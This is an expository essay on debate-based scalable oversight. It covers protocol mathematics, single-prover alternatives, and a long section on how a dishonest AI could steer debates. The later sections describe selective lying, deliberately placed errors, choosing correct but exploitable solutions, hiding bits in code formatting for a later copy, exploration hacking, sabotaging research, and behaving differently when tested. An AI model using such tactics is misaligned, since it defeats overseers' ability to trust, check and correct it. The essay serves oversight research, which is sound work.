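If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step in her argument is wrong. Bob can find it by checking the steps in order, because each one is small enough for a person to judge and he can predict the judgment. This takes little more computing time than working out the answer, and he wins even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Obfuscation doesn't help her, because she has to explain every subclaim. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors, for example, she would have to write out about $2^{1024}$ divisions.

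The judge has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a circuit made of elementary operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's choice, that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads about $\log_2 s+3$ bits. With a trillion gates, that is 43 bits, though Alice still has to write down a trillion values.

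Doubly-efficient debate is impractical for many questions because Alice has to write out her full argument. The paper on prover–estimator debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues points out that, for a pull request, she would need documentation that already answered every plausible criticism. If her answer rests on learned patterns, the full argument may be too long to write, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that splitting it recursively brings back the original problem.

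The 2023 paper also covers human judgments that vary from person to person. In its example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because she expects 75% of people to see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. In this version, the stability condition is that if the probabilities of all the judgments shift slightly, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most *K* times as much. The number of ratings needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the paper, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis could probably lower that.

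### Rejecting fragile arguments and sampling the rest

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues keeps the recursion, so Alice doesn't have to write everything out, but it lets Bob reject arguments that are too fragile. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Everyone has agreed on a rule for combining these answers, such as a majority vote. If the rule doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
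3. Bob calculates ρ for the argument, using the answers Alice gave. If it is above a limit set in advance, she loses immediately.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice splits that subclaim, and the process repeats.
5. After *d* levels of splitting, the judge answers the remaining statement. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

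Bob's calculation is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which one makes a sum as small as possible while keeping certain other sums large enough. He gives each subclaim *i* a weight $t_i$ of zero or more and solves

$$\min \sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every set } B \text{ whose reversal changes the result}.$$

"Reversal" means changing Alice's answer on every subclaim in *B*. The smallest possible total equals ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its share of that total.

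In the argument from 99 papers with 66 in favour, overturning the majority takes 17 errors, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others zero. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob checks one of the 66 at random.

If the argument also has one indispensable step, that step needs a weight of 1, which raises the total to about 4.9. Bob then checks the indispensable step about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time. If he were equally likely to check any of the 67, he would check the indispensable step only 1.5% of the time.

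In general, the linear program has a condition for every set of subclaims that would overturn the result, and there can be almost $2^q$ such sets for *q* subclaims. For a majority vote or a chain, Bob can write down the weights directly, but for a complicated rule with 99 subclaims, solving the linear program might take too long.

### Why Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and her argument passes both checks. Some of her answers to the subclaims must then be wrong, because correct answers would have given the correct result. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Reversing her answers on *B* would make them all correct and change the result, so the weights in *B* add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Therefore

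$$\Pr[\text{Bob picks a subclaim in } B]=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_j t_j}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If he does, Alice is defending a wrong answer again, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After *d* levels, the probability that she has either failed a check or reached a statement on which the judge disagrees with her is at least

$$\left(\frac1\rho\right)^d=\rho^{-d}.$$

Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong or estimate how likely each one is to be right.

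With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64 per run. The chance that a false claim survives *N* independent runs is at most $(63/64)^N$, which falls below 1% at *N* = 293. If each split has 99 subclaims, the full tree has $99^3$ = 970,299 leaves, so the judge checks about one leaf in every 3,300. Alice has to write up to 297 answers per run, or about 87,000 in total, which is still far less than the whole tree.

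| Levels of splitting (*d*) | Chance of catching a false claim per run, at least | Runs for 99% confidence | Leaves in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | about 18,900 | about 940 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 4.8 million | about $9\times10^{19}$ |

This also takes much less computation than the limit proved for prover–estimator debate. In the example with ten levels of three-way majorities, that limit exceeded ten trillion operations for each bit of the question, while the new protocol needs 264 runs.

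The factoring example shows why the rules also have to limit depth. Each time Alice cuts a range in half, ρ is only 2, so her argument would pass every sensitivity check. But after 1,024 cuts, the chance of catching her is just $2^{-1024}$ per run. If the rules allow only three levels and a ρ of 4, she can split each range into at most four parts, and her smallest ranges still contain about $2^{1018}$ numbers. Her argument then fails because no judge could check a range that large.

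### Honesty against any opponent

A strategy is dominant if no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant for an Alice with a stable argument because she wins every run however Bob plays. Bob's sampling rule gives him his $\rho^{-d}$ chance against any dishonest Alice, and enough runs raise this to near certainty. In prover–estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, though their paper is theoretical.

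Bob doesn't need training to sample, since a short program can do it. A capable model could do better than sampling, because if it can identify the false subclaim at every level, it can choose that one each time and win in a single run. Letting Bob choose freely wouldn't endanger an honest Alice, because her guarantee holds for any choice he makes.

However, the incentive in one run may be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice always wins, while a lying Alice may win 63 times out of 64. This difference exists on every question, but it may be as little as 1.6 percentage points, and a training process would have to learn from it. Developers can increase the difference by running each debate 293 times and declaring Alice the loser if she loses even once.

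This only works if the judge makes almost no mistakes. If the judge gave the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 293 runs about 95% of the time. Counting losses would be fairer, since the honest Alice would lose 1% of her runs and the dishonest one at least 2.5%. But telling these rates apart with 99% confidence in both directions would take roughly 1,500 runs. If the judge is consistently wrong about a particular leaf, repeating the debate doesn't help at all. The theorem avoids the problem by treating the judge's answers as the truth. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lists as an open problem whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some questions.

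### Could another protocol need fewer checks?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that Bob is honest, works with the judge, and can see the whole tree with Alice's answers. Let *m* be the number of leaves for which Bob and the judge together look up the human answer. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ when the subclaims have their correct answers, then to be right 99% of the time they need

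$$m\ \ge\ 0.98\,\rho^d.$$

For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 63 leaves. The protocol uses 293, which is less than five times as many.

The proof uses the probabilities that Bob and the judge look at each leaf, which add up to at most $m$. Because the argument is sensitive, some set of leaves whose probabilities add up to at most $m/\rho^d$ can overturn the conclusion. If the human answers were different only on those leaves, the right conclusion would change, but Bob and the judge would usually see the same evidence, so a dishonest Alice wants to hide her errors in such a set.

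Doubly-efficient debate doesn't beat this bound, even though its judge checks only one step, because the bound also counts Bob's predictions of what a person would say. To find the wrong step, Bob may have to predict the answer for every leaf, and the example has 970,299 leaves.

The result requires every leaf to have a different question. If they all had the same one, a single answer would settle them all. The result also assumes that Bob and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for answers, one question at a time. Classical interactive proofs avoid limits of this kind by using the code of the computation they check, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment.

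The assumption also leaves out much of what a trained system might know, such as where bugs tend to occur. A Bob who has learned this may be able to tell that a high-level subclaim is false without predicting the answer to any leaf below it. Li and colleagues ask whether a better protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. The bound doesn't rule out such a protocol when Bob has shortcuts of this kind.

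### Proofs with one AI system

If a short program can play Bob, the judges may not need a second AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) responds to the worry that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which argues for the truth. It replaces debate with proofs in which a single system, the prover, convinces a much weaker verifier.

Their method works for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a share *r* of the human answers is wrong. In one version, the prover lists every question it would ask a person, along with the answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list that stops it from changing the list later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that the answers on the list lead to its conclusion. The verifier picks about 2/*r* entries at random and checks them with a person. If the conclusion is false, more than a share *r*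 of the answers must be wrong, so the chance of missing all of them is at most

$$(1-r)^{2/r}\le e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%.$$

Repeating the procedure makes this smaller. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, there is still a majority after any 16 errors. Then *r* is about 16%, and the verifier checks 13 papers.

A single indispensable step rules out this saving. If one wrong answer out of 100 can overturn the result, *r* is below 1%, and the verifier must check more than 100 answers. The protocol by Li and colleagues handles the same argument with a ρ of 4.9, because Bob can check the indispensable step more often. It also lets Alice choose her decomposition as she goes, whereas Chen and colleagues require the whole computation to be specified at the start. They suggest making fragile steps robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random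 mistakes, but not if everyone has the same misunderstanding.

Chen and colleagues have a second method that needs only one query and doesn't require a robust computation. It assumes that a low-degree polynomial gives the answers, which is possible for a database after a standard conversion. But the verifier must query the polynomial at a random point, which usually doesn't correspond to any question in the original database, so nobody could put the query to a human judge.

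*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the proofs for robust computations more efficient by saving and restoring the AI model's state. The verifier returns the prover to the same saved state before each question, so the prover can't adapt its answer to the other questions. This replaces the cryptographic fingerprint. However, if the prover could store information outside the saved state, for example by writing files or sending messages, it could remember earlier questions and the guarantee would no longer hold.

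Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. An image classifier stood in for the human judge and correctly guessed the digit from six visible pixels 59.4% of the time. The computation determined whether a majority of these partial views supported a given digit. With about 67 million views, the verifier needed a median of 80 answers from the classifier, roughly 840,000 times fewer than a full count would require.

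But they used only images on which the method should work. They went through the test set in order and kept the first 50 images for which a small version of the computation gave the right digit and tolerated errors in at least an eighth of the answers. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that arbitrary images would be robust enough. They also note that the verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover, by sampling views. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and what resources it uses, but it doesn't measure how common robust questions are.

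*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) presents another single-prover method, which needs neither a robust computation nor an honest opponent. Whoever answers the prover's questions digitally signs each answer, and the prover then proves that the signed answers support its conclusion. This suits a database or a laboratory that can sign its results automatically. It saves no human effort if the answers come from people, because the prover can't sign its own predictions of what they would say.

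### How many true answers can win?

For arguments within the sensitivity limit, the chance of catching a lie no longer depends on how common hard questions are. The average guarantee of prover–estimator debate allowed wrong verdicts on all 400 pull requests about passwords. With 293 runs per pull request and a reliable judge, if Alice lied about all 400, the expected number of uncaught lies would be at most four. Doubling the runs would lower that maximum to about 0.04.

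Completeness still depends on the question distribution. An honest Alice can win only if the true answer has a decomposition with a small ρ at every split, and she can find it and answer all its subclaims. As in prover–estimator debate, the lack of a stable argument doesn't lead the judge to accept a lie, but it may leave the judge without an answer.

On such questions, the incentive to be honest can disappear. Suppose the judge can check papers directly, the limit on ρ is 4, and exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim. The claim is true, but if Alice reports the true count, ρ is 50 and she loses immediately. If she pretends that 66 papers support it, her argument passes the sensitivity check, and Bob picks one of the 16 invented supporters only 24% of the time. If she denies the claim and pretends that 66 papers fail to support it, he catches her 26% of the time. In a single run, she does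 best by defending the true answer with false evidence, and lying about the answer is almost as good. Over hundreds of runs, all three strategies lose, so training gives her no useful incentive to be honest. Li and colleagues promise that honesty is the best strategy on each question, but for a true answer this holds only if Alice has a stable argument.

The share of questions with this problem should be easier to measure than the rate of obfuscated arguments, because the failures are visible. Developers could draw questions from μ and have Alice defend both "yes" and "no" on each. With enough runs and a reliable judge, the false answer will almost never survive. If neither answer survives, either the true one has no stable argument or Alice couldn't find and defend it. If neither answer survived on 300 of 1,000 questions, the protocol would fail to give a verdict on about 30% of them, and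 the developers would know which ones. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet their robustness condition.

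## Can a dishonest system steer debates toward questions where it can win?

An error rate measured on questions drawn from μ holds only while new questions follow the same distribution. A dishonest system might change the distribution, or it might leave it unchanged and lie only on questions where it expects to succeed. An average-case guarantee doesn't rule out either strategy. No published experiment seems to have found a trained debater using either one, and both would be difficult for practical reasons.

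Steering is a dishonest system's influence over which questions, answers or subclaims come up for debate. It can take several routes:

- **Choosing among acceptable answers.** Many requests have thousands of good answers, and the system can pick one that also serves another aim.
- **Choosing the subclaims.** As in the factoring example, a debater can split an easy question into subclaims that nobody can check.
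- **Influencing which tasks arise.** A system that designs a program also affects what people will later ask about it. If it puts all the logic into one giant function, later reviews will be about code whose bugs are hard to locate.
- **Lying selectively.** The system answers nearly every question honestly and lies only where a lie is useful and likely to survive.

### The same number of errors, placed on purpose

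In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI points out that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε. The standard theory assumes that failures occur at random, according to the data distribution. In the worst case for safety, an advanced model can control where they occur.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets 10,000 of them (1%) wrong. Only 100 of the decisions, such as approving changes to the code that controls who can log in, could lead to serious harm. If the errors fall at random, about one of those 100 decisions will be wrong. If an attacker needs at least 20 of them to be wrong, the probability of that is less than one in $10^{19}$. A system that places its errors deliberately can get all 100 wrong and make its other 9,900 errors elsewhere. An overseer who knows only the error rate cannot tell these two systems apart.

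### How a shift in the questions raises the error rate

The damage from a change in the questions is easy to bound if the change is limited. Let *B* be the set of questions the system answers wrongly, and let ν be the distribution of questions in use. If no question is more than *K* times as likely under ν as it was under μ, then

$$\nu(B)=\sum_{x\in B}\nu(x)\ \le\ K\sum_{x\in B}\mu(x)=K\mu(B)\ \le\ K\varepsilon.$$

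An error rate of 1% in training can therefore grow to at most 10% when *K* is 10. When *K* is 100, the limit is 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the error rate. The system reaches the limit if all the extra probability goes to questions it gets wrong.

A hundredfold shift can happen without any steering. Suppose 1% of the training questions are about handling passwords, and a company that makes password software asks about nothing else. Each of those questions is now 100 times as likely as it was in training. If the system's training errors made up that entire 1%, it is wrong about everything the company asks. If a question could never come up under μ, no finite *K* is large enough.

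The calculation also applies to selective lying if *K* measures how much more a decision matters than the average one. In the example with a million decisions, 100 account for all the serious harm, so each of those matters 10,000 times as much as the average decision. An error rate of 1% is useless when *K* is that large.

Developers could try to compensate by making ε smaller, but this takes much more computation. To keep the error rate at 1% after a hundredfold shift, they would need an error rate of 0.01% in training. In prover–estimator debate, the upper bound on the computation Bob needs grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it would become 10,000 times as large.

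### Many good answers to one request

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes a form of steering that requires no false statements. People give AI systems under-specified tasks, such as writing a program or suggesting experiments, which have many correct solutions. A misaligned system can choose correct solutions that together do harm, for example by leaving openings for a later attack. Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau gives the example of a research assistant whose answers all look reasonable but, over many requests, steer people away from a promising line of research.

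Suppose one in 1,000 acceptable programs contains a weakness that an attacker could use later. A system that chose at random among acceptable programs would deliver a weak one about once in 1,000 requests, while a system that looked for the weakness could deliver one every time. The choice can also carry a hidden message. If a program contains 300 places where either of two spellings or spacings would do, the system can store 300 bits by choosing among the $2^{300}$ equivalent versions. That is enough for about 37 characters of ordinary text, which a later copy of the system could read.

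Debating whether the answer is correct does not help here, because the answer is correct. Even the per-question guarantee of the protocol by Li and colleagues would not rule this out.

An obvious remedy is to make the system choose at random among the good answers. Some training methods already reward variety, but Pfau and Irving note that finding the policy with the most variety is usually infeasible, and that a system that falls short of it can add variety that does nothing for safety, such as random variable names. Another idea is to accept only solutions whose cryptographic hash begins with, for example, 20 zero bits. The system then has to produce about a million solutions before one qualifies, which limits its freedom to choose. But a program hundreds of lines long may have thousands of bits of freedom, and removing each additional bit doubles the work. UK AISI adds that if the hash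 covers the text of the answer, the system can keep the solution it wants and reword it until the hash qualifies.

Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. For a given request, Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who cannot see the rule, gives her answer.
3. If the rule does not flag her answer, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer of similar quality that the rule does not flag.

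Suppose eight plans are equally good and Bob's rule flags only one. If Alice always recommends the same plan, Bob will learn to flag it and win by offering another. If she picks at random, he wins only one time in eight, so the game rewards her for spreading her choices. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one near it of about the same quality. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are harmless if she spreads her choices evenly. They call this a weak goal, and it would be a poor safety record, since up to half of her answers could still be harmful.

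To keep the game manageable, Bob could state his rule as a short description, and a language model could determine which answers it covers. A short description can't specify an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from that kind of variety.

A commenter doubted that the game would push Alice toward harmless answers. If Bob can write a rule that flags harmful answers, he can also write the opposite rule, which flags harmless ones. An Alice who would otherwise always be harmless would then have a reason to do harm about half the time. A respondent argued that most of Bob's rules would have nothing to do with safety, and that answers serving several harmful aims at once tend to be visibly worse. The game might therefore stop Alice from choosing weaknesses that all serve the same aim. The respondent conceded that keeping out every weakness would require a very strong assumption,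 which probably fails for hidden weaknesses in code.

The commenter preferred to penalize answers that a person doing the same work would have been unlikely to write. This discourages strange choices directly, but it needs a steady supply of human work for comparison, and it holds the system back once it is better than people. The commenter also disputed the example of research advice. If a judge can recognize an overlooked flaw once somebody mentions it, an answer that mentions it should beat one that doesn't, so ordinary training would reward mentioning it. The problem is harder when nobody can explain the harm convincingly, or when the harm comes from a series of choices that no judge sees together.

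### Finding the questions that defeat an opponent

To lie selectively or to influence which tasks arise, a dishonest system needs to know where its opponent will fail. Complexity theory has a striking result about how easily such places can be found. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, prove that if P ≠ NP, then

$$\forall A\ \ \exists D:\quad \Pr_{x\sim D_n}\big[A(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big]\ >\ \tfrac16\quad\text{for infinitely many } n.$$

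Here *A* is any deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that tries to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, and *D* is a distribution of formulas that an efficient program can sample. Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma prove a similar theorem for randomized algorithms. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises the error rate in that theorem to just under one third.

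The proof gives a procedure that takes the description of *A* and produces at most three formulas, at least one of which *A* gets wrong. It works at every length *n* for which the formula in the second step is true, and uses *A* to find its own mistakes:

1. Turn *A* into a search for solutions. Whenever *A* accepts a formula, set one variable to 0 and then to 1, and ask *A* about both results. If *A* rejects both, it has contradicted itself, so at least one of its three answers is wrong. Otherwise, continue with a version it accepted until every variable has a value.
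2. Write a formula that expresses the statement "some formula of length *n* has a solution that this search does not find". This is possible because anyone who has the formula and its solution can check the statement efficiently. If *A* fails to solve satisfiability, the statement is true for infinitely many *n*.
3. Run the search on this new formula. If *A* rejects it, that is a mistake. If *A* contradicts itself, the three formulas involved include a mistake. If the search succeeds, its result contains a solvable formula on which the search fails, and running the search on that formula exposes a mistake.

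To use this procedure in a debate, a dishonest debater would need its opponent's full description. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so it has a close copy of its opponent to study, but being able to ask the opponent questions is not enough. The formula in the second step has to encode every operation the opponent performs, and for a large language model it would be enormous. The resulting formulas are also statements about the algorithm's own errors, unlike the questions someone would ask about a pull request.

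Another limit is that the distribution depends on the algorithm, so if developers retrain the honest debater, the old hard questions may no longer be hard for it. Gutfreund and colleagues construct a single distribution that works against every efficient algorithm, but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time, and the guaranteed error rate may shrink slowly toward zero as the formulas get longer.

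The theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues rules out a world they call Super-Heuristica, in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but one method does well on every distribution that an efficient program can sample. So if finding flaws in arguments is as hard as NP-complete problems are, an honest debater's method cannot do well on every distribution of questions that somebody could feasibly produce. It may do very well on μ, but an average-case guarantee for μ does not carry over to other distributions that a dishonest system might arrange.

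### How misjudged debates affect learning

Steering during training could do more damage than the number of misjudged debates suggests, because the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. In the model that Lechner and colleagues study, questions arrive one at a time. The debaters propose an answer and exchange arguments, and the judge tells them which answer the arguments support. The debaters never see the true answer, so they must learn from the verdicts what the judge will accept.

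Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters would make in the worst case if the judge never erred. Suppose instead that the judge gives a wrong verdict in *k* rounds. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some families of possible judges, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *kd*. They also give a randomized strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any such family.

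In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each prediction. If *k* of the labels are wrong, the learner makes roughly $k+\sqrt{kd}+d$ mistakes, where *d* is now a similar measure of difficulty. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 100 mistakes when *k* = 20 and *d* = 50, compared with 1,000 for learning through debate. Over 100,000 questions, debaters learning from a judge who was wrong 0.02% of the time would be wrong 1% of the time.

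In one example, the correct answer is the same for every question, and for each question one of the four possible exchanges of arguments misleads the judge. If the judge makes no other errors, cooperating debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they see. If the judge also misjudges 100 rounds on average, every strategy leads to at least 150 mistakes on average.

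These results fit steering better than they fit ordinary carelessness, because the general lower bound lets an adversary choose which rounds the judge gets wrong. But the debaters in the model cooperate to learn the truth, so neither is the adversary. The lower bound also concerns families of judges that Lechner and colleagues constructed for the proof, and real judges may be easier to learn from.

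One defence would be to stop debates from reaching questions that people misjudge. UK AISI asks whether the estimator in prover–estimator debate could block questions that exploit a systematic human bias. In a discussion of its agenda, UK AISI outlined another approach, which assumes that people answer some unknown share ε of questions wrongly. The protocol would check whether an adversary could change the final answer by choosing which questions make up that share. If so, it would report uncertainty.

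### What makes steering difficult

In many uses, people choose the questions. For example, a system that only reviews programmers' pull requests has little influence over which ones arrive next. An agent that works alone for hours has more influence. If overseers hold a debate about each of its actions, its own earlier choices produce most of the questions.

A system that lies selectively also has to recognize which lies will survive debate. Suppose a lie would survive on 100 of 10,000 questions. The system correctly identifies 90 of them but also wrongly picks 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 questions. If it lies on all 585, the debates expose 85% of its lies, and training penalizes it for them. For half its lies to succeed, it would have to wrongly pick fewer than 1% of the 9,900.

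Obfuscated arguments make it easier for a dishonest debater to steer toward questions where it can win. If the debater knows its argument contains a flaw but cannot find it, it has good reason to think an equally able opponent cannot find it either. Predicting whether the judge will believe the argument is harder.

Biased choices may also leave a pattern. Suppose ten software libraries would serve equally well and a system recommends one of them in 40 of 100 projects. Random choice would give about ten, with a standard deviation of three, so 40 would show a clear preference. People could then ask why the system prefers that library, though honest systems can have such preferences too. Or suppose a system gives wrong verdicts on 400 of 10,000 code changes, and all 400 involve passwords. Independent reviewers who checked 20 of the password-related changes would find the problem at once, while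 20 changes drawn at random from the 10,000 would include a wrong verdict only about 55% of the time. Targeted reviews work only if somebody thinks of the right category, and a system could select its cases by a feature nobody has thought to check.

Developers can also keep training the system while it is in use, so that it adapts as the questions change. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a limit on the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. Let *c* be the most that one decision can cost, *s* the number of decisions between updates, *T* the total number of decisions, and ε the share of errors that training leaves. Up to constant factors, the limit is

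$$c\,s\sqrt{T}+c\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

With *s* = 10, ε = 1% and a million decisions, each term equals 10,000*c*, or 1% of *c* per decision. After 100 million decisions, the first term falls to 0.1% of *c* per decision, but the second is still 1%. Continued training can therefore remove most of the loss from changing questions, but not the errors that the debates fail to catch. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* also notes that a limit on average loss still allows single errors, and calls for ways to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

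UK AISI mentions another partial defence, which is to average over many outputs so that no single response determines the result. This works against occasional bad answers but not against a bias shared by all the answers.

### What a debate safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Their main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

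1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to the best available strategies.
2. When they play this way, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below ε during use.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error has the worst possible result, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They do not try to predict which errors will remain. Safety then depends on the setting, where causing serious harm must take at least some number *Z* of bad actions.

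The developers therefore put the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and produces something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They use a debate to evaluate every action and regularly train the agent on the results. The finished paper goes through several more debates with a specially trained checker, and people use the paper only if it passes every time.

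If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, it takes about 100 bad actions, so *Z* has to be well above 100. This calculation only works if the error limit holds within each run. An average error rate of 1% over 100 runs allows 10,000 bad actions, and an agent that behaved perfectly in the first 99 runs could take all 10,000 in the last one. The resets and frequent updates are meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if the agent can coordinate across runs. They mention that copies of the same model might do so without communicating, because they reason alike.

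Checking the paper repeatedly helps only if debate usually catches the lie. If a false paper has a 5% chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, it passes three in a row about once in 8,000 times. If the agent has found a falsehood that passes 95% of the time, it passes all three 86% of the time.

The argument does not extend to settings where one or two bad actions could be catastrophic. The fourth claim fails by definition in those settings, and developers cannot wait for an error and then correct it through training. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the system takes any of them, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. They do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a successful strategy during training so that training will not reinforce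 it. A debater could use this to withhold counterarguments it did not want people to know about.

### Telling a test from real use

A system that can recognize tests can also lie selectively by behaving well in them and lying only in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

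A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures from tools that examine the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, these tools indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for the earlier model Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

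Both figures come from tests, so they do not show whether the model can tell a test from real work. If it also suspects a test 96% of the time in real use, it cannot use that suspicion to decide when lying is safe. To lie only when it is safe, it has to identify with confidence a particular task that is real and that nobody will check. Developers can make that harder by running debates on a random sample of real tasks, or on every action, as Buhl and colleagues propose.
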